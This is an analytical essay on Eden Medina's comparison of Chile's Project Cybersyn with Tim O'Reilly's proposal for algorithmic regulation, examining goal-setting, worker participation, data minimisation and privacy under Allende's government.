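# Eden Medina's "Rethinking Algorithmic Regulation": what Chile's Project Cybersyn suggests about governing by data

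## O'Reilly's proposal and Project Cybersyn

In algorithmic regulation, an authority states the outcome it wants, collects data on whether that outcome is occurring, and uses a set of rules, usually in software, to make corrections. The American publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed it as a model for government in 2013. The historian of technology Eden Medina responded with *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (Medina, 2015), an essay in the journal *Kybernetes* that treats Project Cybersyn as an early form of algorithmic regulation. Salvador Allende's socialist government built Cybersyn, a computer system for managing state-run industry, in Chile between 1971 and 1973.

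Medina first gave the argument as a keynote talk in October 2014, at the congress of the World Organisation of Systems and Cybernetics (WOSC) in Ibagué, Colombia. WOSC's list of keynote speakers also includes Fernando Flores and Raúl Espejo, two veterans of the Chilean project. A version for general readers, *The Cybersyn Revolution* (2015), ran in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* before the *Kybernetes* essay came out. Medina also wrote the standard history of the project, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). MIT's page *Eden Medina* lists the Edelstein Prize for the history of technology among the book's awards. She now heads MIT's department of science, technology and society.

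Medina drew five lessons from Chile: that the state matters in shaping technology, that older technologies remain valuable, that designers must build in privacy protections, that people should be able to understand algorithms and control them democratically, and that planners should consider people, organisations and machines together instead of relying on a technological fix. All five draw on the comparison with Cybersyn, so their relevance to O'Reilly's proposal depends a good deal on how closely the Chilean system resembled it.

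### O'Reilly's four steps

In *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter of the collection *Beyond Transparency*, O'Reilly complained that governments pile up paper rules and seldom check whether the rules achieve anything. A former chief information officer of Honolulu recalled that when he tried to change things, colleagues told him the law forbade it. When someone checked, the "law" turned out to be a policy set twenty years earlier.

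Regulation outside government often works differently. An autopilot holds a plane on its heading, a credit card company watches charges for fraud, and a doctor adjusts the dose of an anaesthetic. O'Reilly thought that such cases shared four features:

1. a deep understanding of the desired outcome;
2. measurement in real time, to find out whether the outcome is coming about;
3. algorithms, meaning sets of rules, that make adjustments as new data arrive;
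4. a deeper check from time to time on whether the algorithms themselves are correct and perform as expected.

O'Reilly repeated the list in a later book, *WTF?*, with "clear" in place of "deep".

O'Reilly considered the central bank the best example from government. The US Federal Reserve has well-understood goals, public figures show whether it is meeting them, and it tightens or loosens the money supply when those figures move off target. People disagree with particular decisions but mostly accept that somebody should regulate in this way. O'Reilly's example from business was Google, which quickly changes its rules to limit the damage when its software detects a new kind of spam in search results. O'Reilly viewed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, less favorably. Its models flag hedge funds whose results far outstrip those of rivals with the same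 stated methods, but each flag then leads to a long investigation and negotiation over a single case. O'Reilly also admired the passenger ratings on services such as Uber, which drop drivers who provide poor service, and held that ratings ensure a better ride than any amount of government regulation, citing users' experience but no figures.

O'Reilly used the term "algorithmic regulation" loosely. One US government job-search site for veterans cost $5 million a year and had a couple of hundred users, or about $25,000 per user. O'Reilly considered even checking such numbers before renewing a contract a simple kind of algorithmic regulation. But he saw acting by hand as only an "essential first step". He wanted agencies to begin automating their interventions once they knew that their data were sound and the interventions worked.

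### Why Chile hired a cybernetician

O'Reilly's proposal strongly reminded Medina of cybernetics, the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. Feedback means that a system measures the result of its action and uses the measurement to correct what it does next, as a thermostat does with a boiler. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), Medina's archival study of the Chilean project, traces the field to the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues were working on anti-aircraft guns, which had to aim at where a plane was about to be, and developed a theory of prediction and feedback from incomplete information. They came to believe that the same kind of analysis would work for both machines and living things.

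Stafford Beer, a British consultant who had risen through the steel industry without a degree, applied these ideas to management. He wrote that a company, though not alive, has to adapt to its surroundings as an organism does. In a 1971 essay, "The Liberty Machine", he called government an "elaborate and ponderous machine" with "immense inertia". He wanted to replace it with a network of shared information that worked in close to real time and based decisions on data, with no bureaucracy in between. O'Reilly's complaint about rules that nobody revises, made four decades later, is much the same.

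Beer got a chance to build such a system because Chile's government needed help managing state-run industry. Allende won the presidency in 1970 on a promise of democratic socialism, and state control of the most important industries was central to his programme. By the end of 1971 the state held more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies, but had little experience of running them. CORFO, the state development agency, was responsible for managing them. Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in a senior technical post there, knew Beer's work because he had been a student assistant at Beer's consultancy, which the Chilean steel industry had hired in 1962. He invited Beer to Santiago at a fee of $500 a day.

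On 12 November 1971 Beer explained his plan to Allende through an interpreter. The plan centred on Beer's viable system model, which has five levels based on the human nervous system. The lower levels handle daily operations by themselves, much as the body breathes without conscious thought, and the higher levels step in only when the lower ones cannot fix a problem. Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed the analogy easily. He approved the project and, by Beer's account, insisted that the system be decentralised, free of bureaucracy and open to participation by workers.

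### From the factory to the ministry

Cybersyn had four parts. The first to come into use was a network of telex machines, which exchange typed messages. The team extended it from an existing network for tracking satellites. Another part was statistical software that ran on a single mainframe computer. Chilean engineers under Isaquino Benadof wrote it with consultants at the London office of Arthur Andersen. There was also an economic simulator, meant to let officials try out a policy before adopting it. The last part was an operations room, with seven chairs in an inward-facing circle and screens around them for data from the factories. Its designers gave it large buttons to press with the palm of the hand, because Beer assumed that the men in the chairs would not know how to type.

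Work on each plant began with a factory model, a flow chart of the plant's activities. Engineers and operations researchers, who apply mathematical methods to management, visited the plant, talked to managers and workers, and picked out the most important activities. From these they chose the production indices the factory would report, such as raw materials, energy or the share of workers present. Medina's 2006 article gives about five critical variables per factory, while the 2015 essay gives ten to twelve indices. The researchers worked out a normal range for each index. They also set the recovery period, which was how long a factory could try to solve a problem itself before anyone above it was told.

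Once a day the enterprise sent its figures by telex to the computer centre. The software ignored figures within their normal range and checked past data for trends that could warn of trouble in advance. When an index left its range, the software was to issue an alert, which Beer called an "algedonic signal", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. At first the alert went only to the enterprise's government-appointed manager. If the problem was not solved within the recovery period, the alert passed to the CORFO committee for that sector, such as textiles. The next level was CORFO's general management, which could discuss an especially hard or urgent case with the agency's senior officials in the operations room. The top directorate would decide how to intervene only if all of these steps failed.

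Suppose, using invented figures, that a textile mill employs 400 people and its normal range for attendance is 90 to 97 per cent. On Monday 376 people come to work, the mill reports 94 per cent, and no alert is sent. On Tuesday only 336 come, or 84 per cent, and the mill's manager receives an alert that allows four working days for recovery. The manager finds that a bus line has stopped running and hires lorries to fetch people. By Friday 368 workers, or 92 per cent, are back, so the textile committee is not told. If attendance is still at 85 per cent after the four days, the committee is told, and may discover that three other mills depend on the same bus line. Suppose instead that attendance had slipped over a week from 96 to 95, 93, 92 and then 91 per cent. Each figure is within the normal range, but a forecast from the series would fall below 90, and the manager could act before attendance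 dropped that far.

When Medina interviewed him, Benadof remembered the practice differently from this design. He said his office took in the enterprises' figures every afternoon, ran them through the mainframe and sent the results by telex to CORFO's control room, without notifying the enterprises' own managers and without the staged alerts. This is one person's recollection, though he led the Chilean software team. Medina tentatively attributes the gap between plan and practice to the ambition of a project that was still under construction. If Benadof was right, the recovery period played little part in the system's daily operation.

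The software produced its first printout on 21 March 1972. The team planned to have thirty enterprises connected by August of that year, and by May 1973 the system covered more than a hundred nationalised industries, 26.7 per cent of the total. That percentage, which Medina takes from Allende, implies a state sector of at least 375 industries, so the number to be connected had probably more than doubled since the end of 1971. Connecting an enterprise did not guarantee that it would use the system. Staff had to keep reminding managers to send in their figures, and Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, stopped all its work on Cybersyn when the manager who had supported it left.

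Other parts lagged further behind. The simulator never got past the experimental stage. Tests on national statistics gave disappointing results, which Beer and his colleagues blamed on the age of the data. The prototype operations room was not ready until the end of December 1972, could do very little, and never went into service. The telex network was the only component the government used regularly, most famously during a national strike in October 1972. On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces attacked the palace. *Project Cybersyn*, an extract adapted from Medina's book, recounts that Allende was dead by two that afternoon. Work on the system ended with the coup.

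### How far the comparison holds

Medina compares Cybersyn with O'Reilly's list point by point. The government's clear purpose was to raise industrial production, and it measured production as close to real time as its equipment allowed. Algorithms detected changes in a factory's behaviour that could lower output, and alerted officials and managers so they could adjust policy. There was little opportunity to evaluate the algorithms before the coup, though Medina finds it easy to imagine that evaluation would have followed.

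Cybersyn had a clear aim, which Beer described in October 1972 as bringing Chilean industry to full capacity within a year. But the software checked whether an index lay within its normal range, not whether a plant was at full capacity. The range reflected what was usual or acceptable for a plant, which might be below what the plant could do. If the engineers set the range around a mediocre level of output, a factory could stay at that level for years without triggering an alert. This kind of feedback is better suited to keeping production steady than to raising it, although a well-chosen range could help with both.

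The term "real time" has to be read even more generously. Beer's early reports described a tool for controlling the economy in real time, but each enterprise sent its data only once a day. The project first used an IBM 360/50, the best machine available, but processing delays there grew to more than 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy Burroughs 3500. With a delay that long, Tuesday's alert at the imaginary mill would have come on Thursday at the earliest. Still, the older way of gathering economic statistics in Chile took six months. After the 1972 strike, CORFO used the telex network to compile a daily report for the president from data a few days old. This was a very large improvement on what Chilean officials had before, and Medina's phrase about the equipment covers the remaining delay.

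The comparison is weakest on adjustment. In O'Reilly's list, algorithms "make adjustments based on new data". In Medina's restatement, policy makers "use algorithms to assess the new data and adjust government actions accordingly", which moves the adjusting from the software to the people who read its output. Cybersyn fits only Medina's version. Its software alerted people when a number looked wrong, but never altered a production target or redirected a delivery of cotton. The closest parallel in O'Reilly's chapter is the Securities and Exchange Commission's hedge fund flags, which he uses to illustrate a regulator that cannot keep up.

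Medina could fairly reply that O'Reilly did not keep to the strict version of algorithmic regulation either. In his examples, a committee sets policy at the Federal Reserve, and the veterans' website needed no math harder than division. If those count as algorithmic regulation, so does Cybersyn. It lacks the automation that O'Reilly saw as the next stage, and Beer's design does not appear to have been meant to lead there, since the alert was intended to give a human manager time to think. The Chilean case is therefore evidence about government by measurement and human response, but much weaker evidence about government by software that acts on its own.

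The team never checked the algorithms. It tested the simulator against national statistics, but the simulator was a different part of the system, so the test did not show whether the alerts came at the right times. It is a guess that Chile would eventually have checked them, and perhaps an optimistic one, because the government was struggling to survive by 1973.

A later definition suits Cybersyn better. Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation*, applied the term to decision-making systems that continually collect data from the activity they regulate, generate knowledge from it by computation, and use that knowledge to manage risk or alter behaviour in pursuit of a preset goal. The system may refine its operations automatically or only "prompt refinement" of them. Yeung sorted such systems into eight types by three choices: whether the standard of behaviour is fixed or adaptive, whether monitoring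 relies on historic data or predictions, and whether the system executes its decisions or only recommends them. Cybersyn's ranges look like fixed standards, its software used both past data and forecasts, and it recommended actions that people then carried out.

Even "recommending" may be too strong a word, because an alert that attendance has dropped contains no advice about buses. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, an introduction to a collection of papers on the concept, discuss a closer match. Security agencies use software to flag certain travellers, whom human officers then examine further, and two contributors to the collection place this practice between a recommendation and an automatic sanction. Ulbricht and Yeung also note that two United Nations platforms that map haze and cyclones fall outside the original definition, because they display data without recommending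 or deciding anything. By that test the alerts qualify, at least as Beer designed them. An operations room that only displayed figures would not qualify, nor would the telex network when officials used it to send each other messages. Yeung's definition also requires continuous, real-time data collection, which one telex a day hardly satisfies.

Chile made the most use of the part of Cybersyn that relied least on algorithms. The part closest to the modern concept of algorithmic regulation ran for about eighteen months, in a minority of the nationalised industries, and possibly without its staged alerts. Because nobody knows how the system would have worked in the long term, Medina calls parts of her argument "necessarily speculative". She offers Cybersyn as a thought experiment as well as a historical example.

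## Who sets the goals and who controls the system

O'Reilly's first step, a "deep understanding of the desired outcome", leaves open who chooses the outcome. In his chapter for *Beyond Transparency*, he gave the choice to society as a whole. He argued that lawmakers should write into law the results "we care about as a society", such as safety, health, fairness and opportunity, and that regulators should keep revising the detailed rules for achieving them. This works well for spam, because almost everybody with an email account wants less of it and few people object to overriding the spammers. Fairness is harder, since two people who both want a fair tax system may want opposite tax policies.

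### Disagreement about outcomes

Tim McCormick, a reader of the chapter, traced the term "algorithmic regulation" to a post O'Reilly wrote in September 2011 about a $7.6 billion US programme for homeowners facing foreclosure. After eighteen months, the programme had awarded money to only about 7,500 homeowners, while banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million homes. O'Reilly thought the government should have set a target number of homeowners to help, or better still the conditions that would justify changing a loan, and left the rest to the banks.

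Those two goals could lead to different results. Banks could reach a target number fastest by helping the borrowers least behind on their payments. To set conditions, the government would have to decide whether someone who had borrowed recklessly deserved help, and how much of the loss the lender should bear. The government could use good data to count the loans the banks had changed, but not to settle either question.

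In February 2014 McCormick asked O'Reilly on Twitter whether the first step can work for "wicked problems", since people bring conflicting values to them. The term comes from a 1973 essay by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber on planning problems that have no agreed goal. O'Reilly replied that being unable to solve every problem was no reason to ignore techniques that work better for others. This is a sensible defence of the method, but it leaves out much of politics, which concerns wicked problems. McCormick then suggested San Francisco's housing policies as a test case and asked what the goal would be. O'Reilly did not answer in the exchange that McCormick published. Tenants want lower rents, many owners want their homes to keep their value, and some of both want no new buildings on their street.

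O'Reilly later gave a fuller answer in *WTF?*. Both sides should debate the objectives of a regulation and, once they agree, compare ways of achieving them and decide how to measure success. But he had little patience with the bargaining through which legislatures usually settle disagreements about objectives. He once told Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that figures from his publishing business showed online piracy to be a smaller problem than supporters of an anti-piracy bill claimed. Pelosi answered that Congress had to balance the interests of Silicon Valley against those of Hollywood. This shocked O'Reilly, who thought that representatives should gather data and make an informed decision for the public instead of balancing lobbies against each other. His figures could have helped Congress estimate the losses from piracy, but Congress would still have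 had to decide how large a burden on internet companies was acceptable to reduce those losses.

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2014), in *The rise of data and the death of politics*, objected to the separation of ends from means. He wrote that everybody wants education, health and security, and that the political argument has been about how to get them, particularly whether through the market or the state. If people see the choice as one between slow paper rules and quick digital feedback, they lose sight of that argument. Morozov called the result "politics without politics", in which disagreement looks like a problem that more data will solve, even though it arises from conflicts of economic interest or ideology.

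Morozov's example was the *redditometro*, an Italian tool that compares what people spend with the income they declare. It may catch an ordinary taxpayer who hides some earnings, but Morozov thought it useless against very rich families who move their money offshore or get exemptions written into the law. Such a tool might still pass O'Reilly's fourth step, the periodic check that the algorithms perform as expected. Morozov therefore wanted to add the question "for whom are they working?"

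Morozov was not entirely fair to O'Reilly. He said that algorithmic regulation turns attention away from corporate wrongdoing and towards the constant electronic guidance of individuals, yet O'Reilly complains about big banks in his chapter and asks for closer, continuous regulation of financial markets. But Morozov's question is worth asking about O'Reilly's favourite example, the ride services. In *WTF?* O'Reilly describes the goals of their software as simple, such as picking up the passenger within three minutes and keeping drivers' ratings above 4.5 stars. These are the passenger's goals. Drivers complained that lower fares made them work longer for the same money. O'Reilly accepted that it was unclear whether Uber and Lyft were taking everyone's interests into account, and asked them to publish more data. The data would help establish what drivers earn, but someone would still have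 to decide whether a shorter wait for passengers justifies lower pay.

A critic had raised the same objection to Cybersyn forty years earlier. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, quotes John Adams's hostile review of a lecture that Beer gave in 1973. Adams wrote that Beer was offering one side in Chile's crisis a tool for greatly strengthening its control. He added that this was a problem "only if there is a dispute about objectives", which Beer and Allende seemed to consider a remote possibility. Chile had just been through a national strike against the government, so such a dispute already existed.

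Medina had noticed a similar gap in Beer's thinking. In a passage from her 2011 book, which rhatto reproduces in *Adds Cybernetics Revolutionaries book summary*, she observes that Beer wanted "competent information" to guide government but did not examine what made information competent, or how cybernetics would settle disagreements among experts. It was also unclear how he would distinguish bureaucracy from the checks and balances that slow a government down but prevent abuse. Beer did plan one channel for public opinion, a separate scheme called Project Cyberfolk, in which people would use meters to signal how satisfied they were with the government at any moment. Such a meter can show that a policy is unpopular, but people cannot use it to say what they would prefer.

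### The state as a counterweight

In her first lesson, Medina looks to the state to set aims that private companies are unlikely to pursue. Her premise is that a state's priorities affect what designers try to build. She writes that much of the history of computing in the United States is tied to the government's interest in command, control and automation. Allende's government instead made raising employment central to its economic plan, promoted new forms of worker participation on the shop floor, and wanted workers' knowledge to inform economic decisions.

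In Medina's account, this environment allowed Beer to see computers as a way to give workers more power. In a 1972 report for the government, he proposed that workers, not managers or government technocrats, should control Cybersyn. He also recommended that workers build the factory models instead of the engineers, because workers knew the shop floor best. They would then help design the system they ran. Beer expected that using their heads as well as their hands would make them feel less alienated from their work.

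Medina concludes that the state can "require (and inspire)" technologists to consider citizens' interests, even where these differ from profit or efficiency. She wants it to stay involved in designing and regulating data systems today, as a counterbalance to the private sector. O'Reilly also wanted an active government, but he mostly wanted it to learn from the methods of companies such as Google, while Medina wants it to supply purposes that such companies lack.

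Medina contrasts Cybersyn with Harry Braverman's account, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), of how American employers used computers. Computer-controlled machinery took over skilled tasks and left people with simpler ones, even in specialised fields such as engineering. In offices, computers made the work more routine and let managers easily monitor how much each operator did. As work sped up, employers would need fewer people. Medina attributes the difference partly to the American government, which was less committed than Allende's to limiting unemployment and encouraging participation.

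The comparison is uneven, though, because Braverman was writing about what American employers did with their machines, while the Chilean side is mostly what a consultant proposed. Finding out whether the Chilean state really produced a different kind of workplace technology requires looking at what happened in the factories.

It is also hard to say how much the Chilean state shaped Beer's thinking. By his own account, which Thomas quotes, he had been investigating autonomy in organisations since the early 1950s. But that work dealt with the freedom of a company's parts to run themselves within the whole, which is quite different from putting workers in charge of the system. Allende had insisted on worker participation when Beer presented the plan to him in 1971, and the 1972 report went well beyond autonomous parts. So the claim that politics widened Beer's ambitions is plausible.

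Medina believes that other political settings can do the same for technologists elsewhere. In *Project Cybersyn Shows All Tech is Political*, an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, she discusses lessons from Chile's system about political technology and innovation outside the Global North.

### What happened in the factories

But Medina's 2006 archival study had already found that the engineers who modelled the factories often bypassed the workers. Most workers did not know that the system existed, so they could hardly have controlled it. In April 1973 a modeller in the textile sector wrote that managers there wanted only a better version of traditional management. The recommendation that workers build the models also came late, since engineers must have modelled at least some plants before the first printout in March 1972.

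Beer's way of running the project may not have helped. He divided the work among small teams that could proceed without the larger group's approval. He thought the usual practice of bringing all the interested parties together to make decisions was wasteful, and in a memo that rhatto reproduces from Medina's book, he complained that it "masquerades as 'democratic'". He was talking about project meetings, not factories, but an engineer who had absorbed this attitude and had many plants to connect in a short time would have had good reason to deal with the manager and move on.

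These findings don't contradict the first half of Medina's lesson, since the government's priorities did open up possibilities that an American manufacturer would probably not have considered. But those priorities had limited influence further down the hierarchy. Although the president asked for worker participation, the engineers and managers between him and the workers had their own habits and pressures, and the government also badly needed to keep production going. A state today that told its technologists to consider the wider public could face the same difficulty.

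In a 1981 critique, the philosopher Werner Ulrich raised an objection that would have applied even if the engineers had consulted everybody. As Thomas reports it, Ulrich distinguished "intrinsic control", a system's ability to keep itself stable without an outside controller, from "intrinsic motivation", autonomy and responsibility in choosing what to do. Beer's viable system model offered only intrinsic control. A thermostat has intrinsic control because it holds a room at twenty degrees, but somebody else chose that temperature. Similarly, the manager of the imaginary textile mill could decide to hire lorries when attendance fell, but nobody at the mill could use the system to decide that safer machines mattered more than attendance.

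Ulrich concluded that Cybersyn "helped" workers only "to be better tools of industrial production". He granted that the political purpose was democratic socialism, but judged the tool itself closer to "managerial fascism". Thomas, who defends Beer, replies that such critics use the word "freedom" too loosely and overlook how much Beer wrote about the different things freedom depends on. Thomas also applies a test from Karl Popper's political philosophy and finds that Chile's leaders were not hostile to democracy. This is a good answer to the charge of fascism but a weaker one to Ulrich's main point, because people can live under an elected government and still have no say over what their factory measures or why.

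Medina's conclusion repeats Ulrich's complaints that Cybersyn had a limited idea of participation, benefited the state more than the workers, and treated whatever computers could identify as the important information. She adds that Beer overlooked the danger that workers might lose power by sharing what they know. For example, an experienced dyer at the mill might explain which vat has to be ready first to keep the looms running. Once this is in the factory model, a manager can plan the day without consulting the dyer, who may lose some leverage in a dispute. A friendly government might never exploit this, but a hostile one could, and one took power in Chile in September 1973. The dictatorship ended the project instead of taking it over, so the danger remained hypothetical.

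The operations room also limited participation because its design assumed that users would be men, a point Medina discusses at more length in the *Jacobin* version. The room was meant for democratic discussion. It had an odd number of chairs to prevent tied votes, and no table, because the designers thought a table encouraged people to shuffle papers. Large buttons would let factory workers, who had no experience of keyboards, take part. Senior officials could not type either, because they had female secretaries. Beer wrote that a keyboard would lead them to "insinuate a girl between themselves and the machinery". He also liked that a man could thump a button to make a point.

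Medina argues that the buttons were a way to eliminate women from the room, and that the design gave power to male factory workers and bureaucrats while denying it to women and clerical workers. The quotation is strong evidence of whom Beer imagined in the chairs. The buttons probably mattered less than his assumption about who would sit there, since women could have pressed them as easily as men, and a keyboard might only have brought women in as typists for the men who made the decisions. The room never went into service, so its design kept no one out of a decision, but the design does show that a team that thought carefully about class could still give very little thought to gender.

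Medina gives this bias its own lesson in *Jacobin*. In the *Kybernetes* essay she gives it only part of a sentence in the conclusion, where she also mentions that the design was divorced from many of Chile's political challenges. She explains there that it is important to think "constructively as well as critically", and that she chose to ask how Cybersyn might help people build better algorithmic regulators and to leave fuller criticism for later work. That is a reasonable choice for a thought experiment, where a proposal that nobody carried out can still be worth considering. It suits the first lesson less well, because that lesson is partly a claim about what a state achieved. In the 2015 essay, Medina writes a good deal about Beer's plans for the workers but rather little about how those plans fared.

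### Changing the organisation as well as the machines

The fifth lesson, that planners should treat people, organisations and machines as one "sociotechnical system", helps to explain why they fared badly. Beer repeatedly complained that people saw Cybersyn as a set of devices, when he had wanted to use those devices to restructure how Chile managed its economy. Medina writes that Beer's colleagues soon learned that the technical problems were often the easiest to solve.

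Medina applies the lesson to government websites that put existing forms online. The form may be quicker to fill in, but the office works as before, and nobody has asked whether it needs the form. In *Jacobin* she extends the argument to "smart cities", which use sensors and mobile apps to manage services. The sociologist Robert Hollands had warned that such projects could attract technically skilled newcomers who displace other workers, and could divert money from other city needs. He wanted planners to start with how people in a city interact and how inequalities of power arise, and only then choose technology that might reduce those inequalities.

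O'Reilly was less guilty of this mistake than one might expect. Several of the examples in *Beyond Transparency* involve changes to organisations. In New York, the city's building and fire inspectors began to cooperate because data analysis had linked illegally converted apartments to a higher risk of fire. The British government reorganised its main website around what people were searching for, although ministries had wanted it to reflect their own priorities. But these changes affected how an agency delivers its services, whereas Beer, at least in his 1972 report, wanted to change who was in charge.

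The strike of October 1972 is the best Chilean evidence for the fifth lesson. Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace for about thirty-five people, including the president, the cabinet, the leaders of the coalition parties and representatives of the national labour federation. He also set up centres for transport, energy, health and other fields. Telex machines, many of them already in place for Cybersyn, linked these to the palace, and a secret telephone network connected 84 numbers. When a factory ran short of fuel, the industrial centre could pass the message to enterprises able to help, bypassing the usual bureaucracy. "Forget technology," Flores said later, because the network consisted of "normal people". In the book that rhatto excerpts, Medina calls this too simple, since the people needed the machines to reach one another. But the same machines had been available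 before the strike. Flores added people with the authority to act on the messages, and the crisis made them willing to do it.

Nothing comparable happened to the daily management of factories. The government asked for worker participation and installed equipment, but left engineers and managers most of their old authority. In April 1973, the textile managers could use the parts of Cybersyn that made their existing job easier and ignore the rest.

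Beer warned in 1973 that his tools could serve oppression if people adopted them without the reorganisation meant to accompany them. The telex link and the statistical software would still work without any worker control. They would also work without the recovery period, and officials in Santiago would then simply have a daily attendance report for each plant. If Benadof remembered the daily routine correctly, Chile may already have been using the tools in something like this way.

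## How much data a government should collect

The factories sent so few figures that officials in Santiago cannot have learned much about each plant, even if they did get a plain daily report on it. Medina bases two of her five lessons on this. Her second lesson is that people can build an advanced system from old equipment and a small amount of data, and her third is that collecting so little protected the factories from the state.

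### Working with what Chile had

Chile had only about fifty computers at the time, most of them outdated, and the government could not easily get more. IBM had cut back its Chilean business after Allende's election because it feared nationalisation, and Burroughs closed its operations there. The Nixon administration's "invisible blockade" further restricted imports of American technology. In 1971 the state computing company had access to four mainframes, all mid-range at best, and Cybersyn could use one. The team therefore gathered its data through several hundred telex machines and kept the computer for processing.

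The operations room also made do with simple technology. Its wall screens looked electronic, but they were acrylic sheets onto which slide projectors behind the wall projected the economic data. Somebody would have had to make a new slide whenever a figure changed, so the screens were poorly suited to a room meant for quick decisions.

Medina compares the telex network with ARPANET, the American military network that preceded the internet. In 1971 ARPANET had fifteen nodes across the continental United States and could carry email. Medina grants that ARPANET was more sophisticated, but points out that Chile's network cost less and needed fewer technical resources. ARPANET connected computers, while the telex network mostly connected people at keyboards, which was what the Chilean government needed in October 1972.

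The strike that month grew to include 40,000 truck drivers and interrupted deliveries of food, fuel and raw materials. Officials used the network, which carried about 2,000 telexes a day, to find out which roads were open, direct supplies and keep factories running. Loeber (2018), in *Big Data, Algorithmic Regulation, and the History of the Cybersyn Project*, writes that the government guaranteed Santiago's food with only about 200 trucks and so made up for the shortages. The claim about shortages is hard to believe, because if every striker normally drove one truck, the government had one for every 200 standing idle, and good information cannot make up for that difference. More likely, the messages helped officials use a few loyal drivers for the most urgent loads.

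Cybersyn's use during the strike is good evidence for old technology but poor evidence for collecting little data. The statistical software worked on the same few figures from each factory every day and could not process news that strikers had blocked a road. Officials wanted as many reports as they could get, on matters that engineers had not selected in advance. The normal ranges and recovery periods did not apply to these messages, so the part of Cybersyn that worked best ran without the protections on which Medina's third lesson depends.

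Medina also has an environmental reason for valuing old equipment. In 2009 people in the United States threw away 29.4 million computers and 129 million mobile devices, and in 2012 the country produced 9.4 million metric tons of electronic waste, more than any other. Much of it goes to places such as China, India and Pakistan, where workers recovering gold from it may come into contact with lead and other toxic metals. By the estimates she cites, a 15-megawatt data centre can also use up to 360,000 gallons of water a day, and the National Security Agency's 65-megawatt centre in Utah needs a million. Those estimates date from 2009 and 2014, and data centres have grown a great deal since.

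Medina recommends repairing devices and keeping them longer, and collecting data more selectively instead of storing as much as possible. Keeping devices longer would clearly reduce waste. The water saved by selective collection would depend on how much of a data centre's work is storage rather than computing, and her figures do not separate the two.

The Chilean team collected little data because it had little choice, not to protect the environment. Soviet planners gathered large amounts of factory data and sent them to a hierarchy of computer centres. Medina writes that Cybersyn "accomplished the same task" with ten to twelve indices from each factory, but watching for unusual figures in about a quarter of the nationalised industries is a much smaller task than planning the Soviet economy. She concedes that technological limits made the small number necessary in the 1970s, whereas a government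 today would have to choose it.

Later uses of Chile's methods, when computers were cheaper, are a better guide to that choice. In *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, Espejo (2022) recalls that he moved to Britain after the coup and kept developing the statistical software, now for microcomputers and called Cyberfilter. His company worked on installing it at firms such as 3M and Hydro Aluminium, and a Uruguayan team used it to track performance indices for the country's president. So managers with better equipment still found a selected set of indicators useful. Espejo adds that his clients cared less about the software than about help understanding their own organisations. This supports Medina's view that much of the value came from the time the Chilean engineers spent deciding what to measure.

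### What the state could not see

In 1973 critics accused Cybersyn of giving the state too much control. In a *New Scientist* editorial that February, J. Hanlon warned that if the system succeeded, Beer would have created "one of the most powerful weapons in history". Adams's review in *Science for People* that spring was titled "Chile: everything under control". In Chile, the right-wing opposition made the charge part of its wider claim that Allende was destroying civil liberties. In a letter to *New Scientist* in March, however, H. Grosch dismissed the project as unrealistic, which implied that it posed less of a threat.

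Medina considers the charges overstated, given how little Cybersyn could do, and traces many of them to Cold War anxieties or a poor grasp of Beer's ideas. Her main argument is that the system's design limited what the state could see and when it could act. A factory operator could follow ten to twelve figures a day, not thousands, so the engineers had to decide what the government needed to know. Most of what happened in a plant stayed invisible to the state, and officials could step in only after the recovery period had run out. In her view, these limits created "a layer of privacy" and protected workers from "Orwellian abuse".

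The exact number of indices hardly affects this argument, since even at twelve per factory, a hundred factories would have sent only 1,200 figures a day. Loeber therefore rejects Morozov's description of Cybersyn as the "socialist origin of Big Data". Loeber takes Big Data to mean storing everything one can, and a Cybersyn built on that principle would have recorded how often workers went to the lavatory.

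The figures also contained no names. An official could have seen that 64 people were missing from the imaginary textile mill on Tuesday, but would have had to ask the manager who they were.

"Privacy" is an awkward word for what Cybersyn protected. The design gave a factory some freedom to solve its own problems, but it gave workers no privacy from their manager. The manager could know all about one dyer's absences even if the factory had full autonomy from Santiago. Most worries about data today concern records attached to a person. Medina mentions fitness trackers, whose data may become evidence in legal disputes. A mill's attendance rate could not be used against a particular worker in that way, so the Chilean safeguards offer little guidance on protecting personal records.

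The recovery period also restrained officials only partly, because it applied to alerts and not to other ways of intervening. The government appointed the managers of these enterprises, so a minister who disliked what one of them was doing could telephone that manager.

In a note to her essay, Medina raises a more serious problem. Beer wanted workers to help set the values at which the system issued alerts, but she found that engineers and operations researchers "almost exclusively" set them. She cites Ulrich's objection that the factory did not decide what counted as an emergency. Suppose the engineers had raised the mill's lower limit for attendance from 90 to 95 per cent and cut the recovery period from four days to one. Monday's 94 per cent would then have triggered an alert, and the textile committee could have been asking questions by Wednesday. The mill would have had much less freedom,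 even though it sent the same figures.

Espejo remembers more consultation than Medina describes, and writes that the engineers agreed the key performance indicators with managers and workers. The two accounts may be compatible, since people can agree to report attendance without deciding that 90 per cent is too low. Where they conflict, Medina's archival research probably deserves more weight than a participant's memory after fifty years, particularly as she also found that engineers often bypassed the workers.

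Medina was less cautious in *Jacobin*, where she wrote that Cybersyn "did not function as a form of abusive centralized control" because of its built-in protections, and that critics had "confused how the system actually operated". In the later *Kybernetes* essay, she writes that Beer "did take pains" to counteract the potential for abuse, and admits that he overstated the system's ability to promote freedom. The later wording is easier to defend because there is good evidence of what Beer intended and designed. The *Jacobin* wording is about how the system operated, which it did for only about eighteen months, unfinished, under a government that still had to face elections. Hanlon was warning about what a successful version might do, and such a short trial cannot show that the warning was wrong.

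### Collecting less or restricting use

The work of typing figures into telex machines and feeding punched cards to a computer no longer limits how much data a government can collect, so a government that wants limits has to set them deliberately. Medina advises asking what data a particular task needs, and remembering that collecting more may invade someone's privacy even when it is easy.

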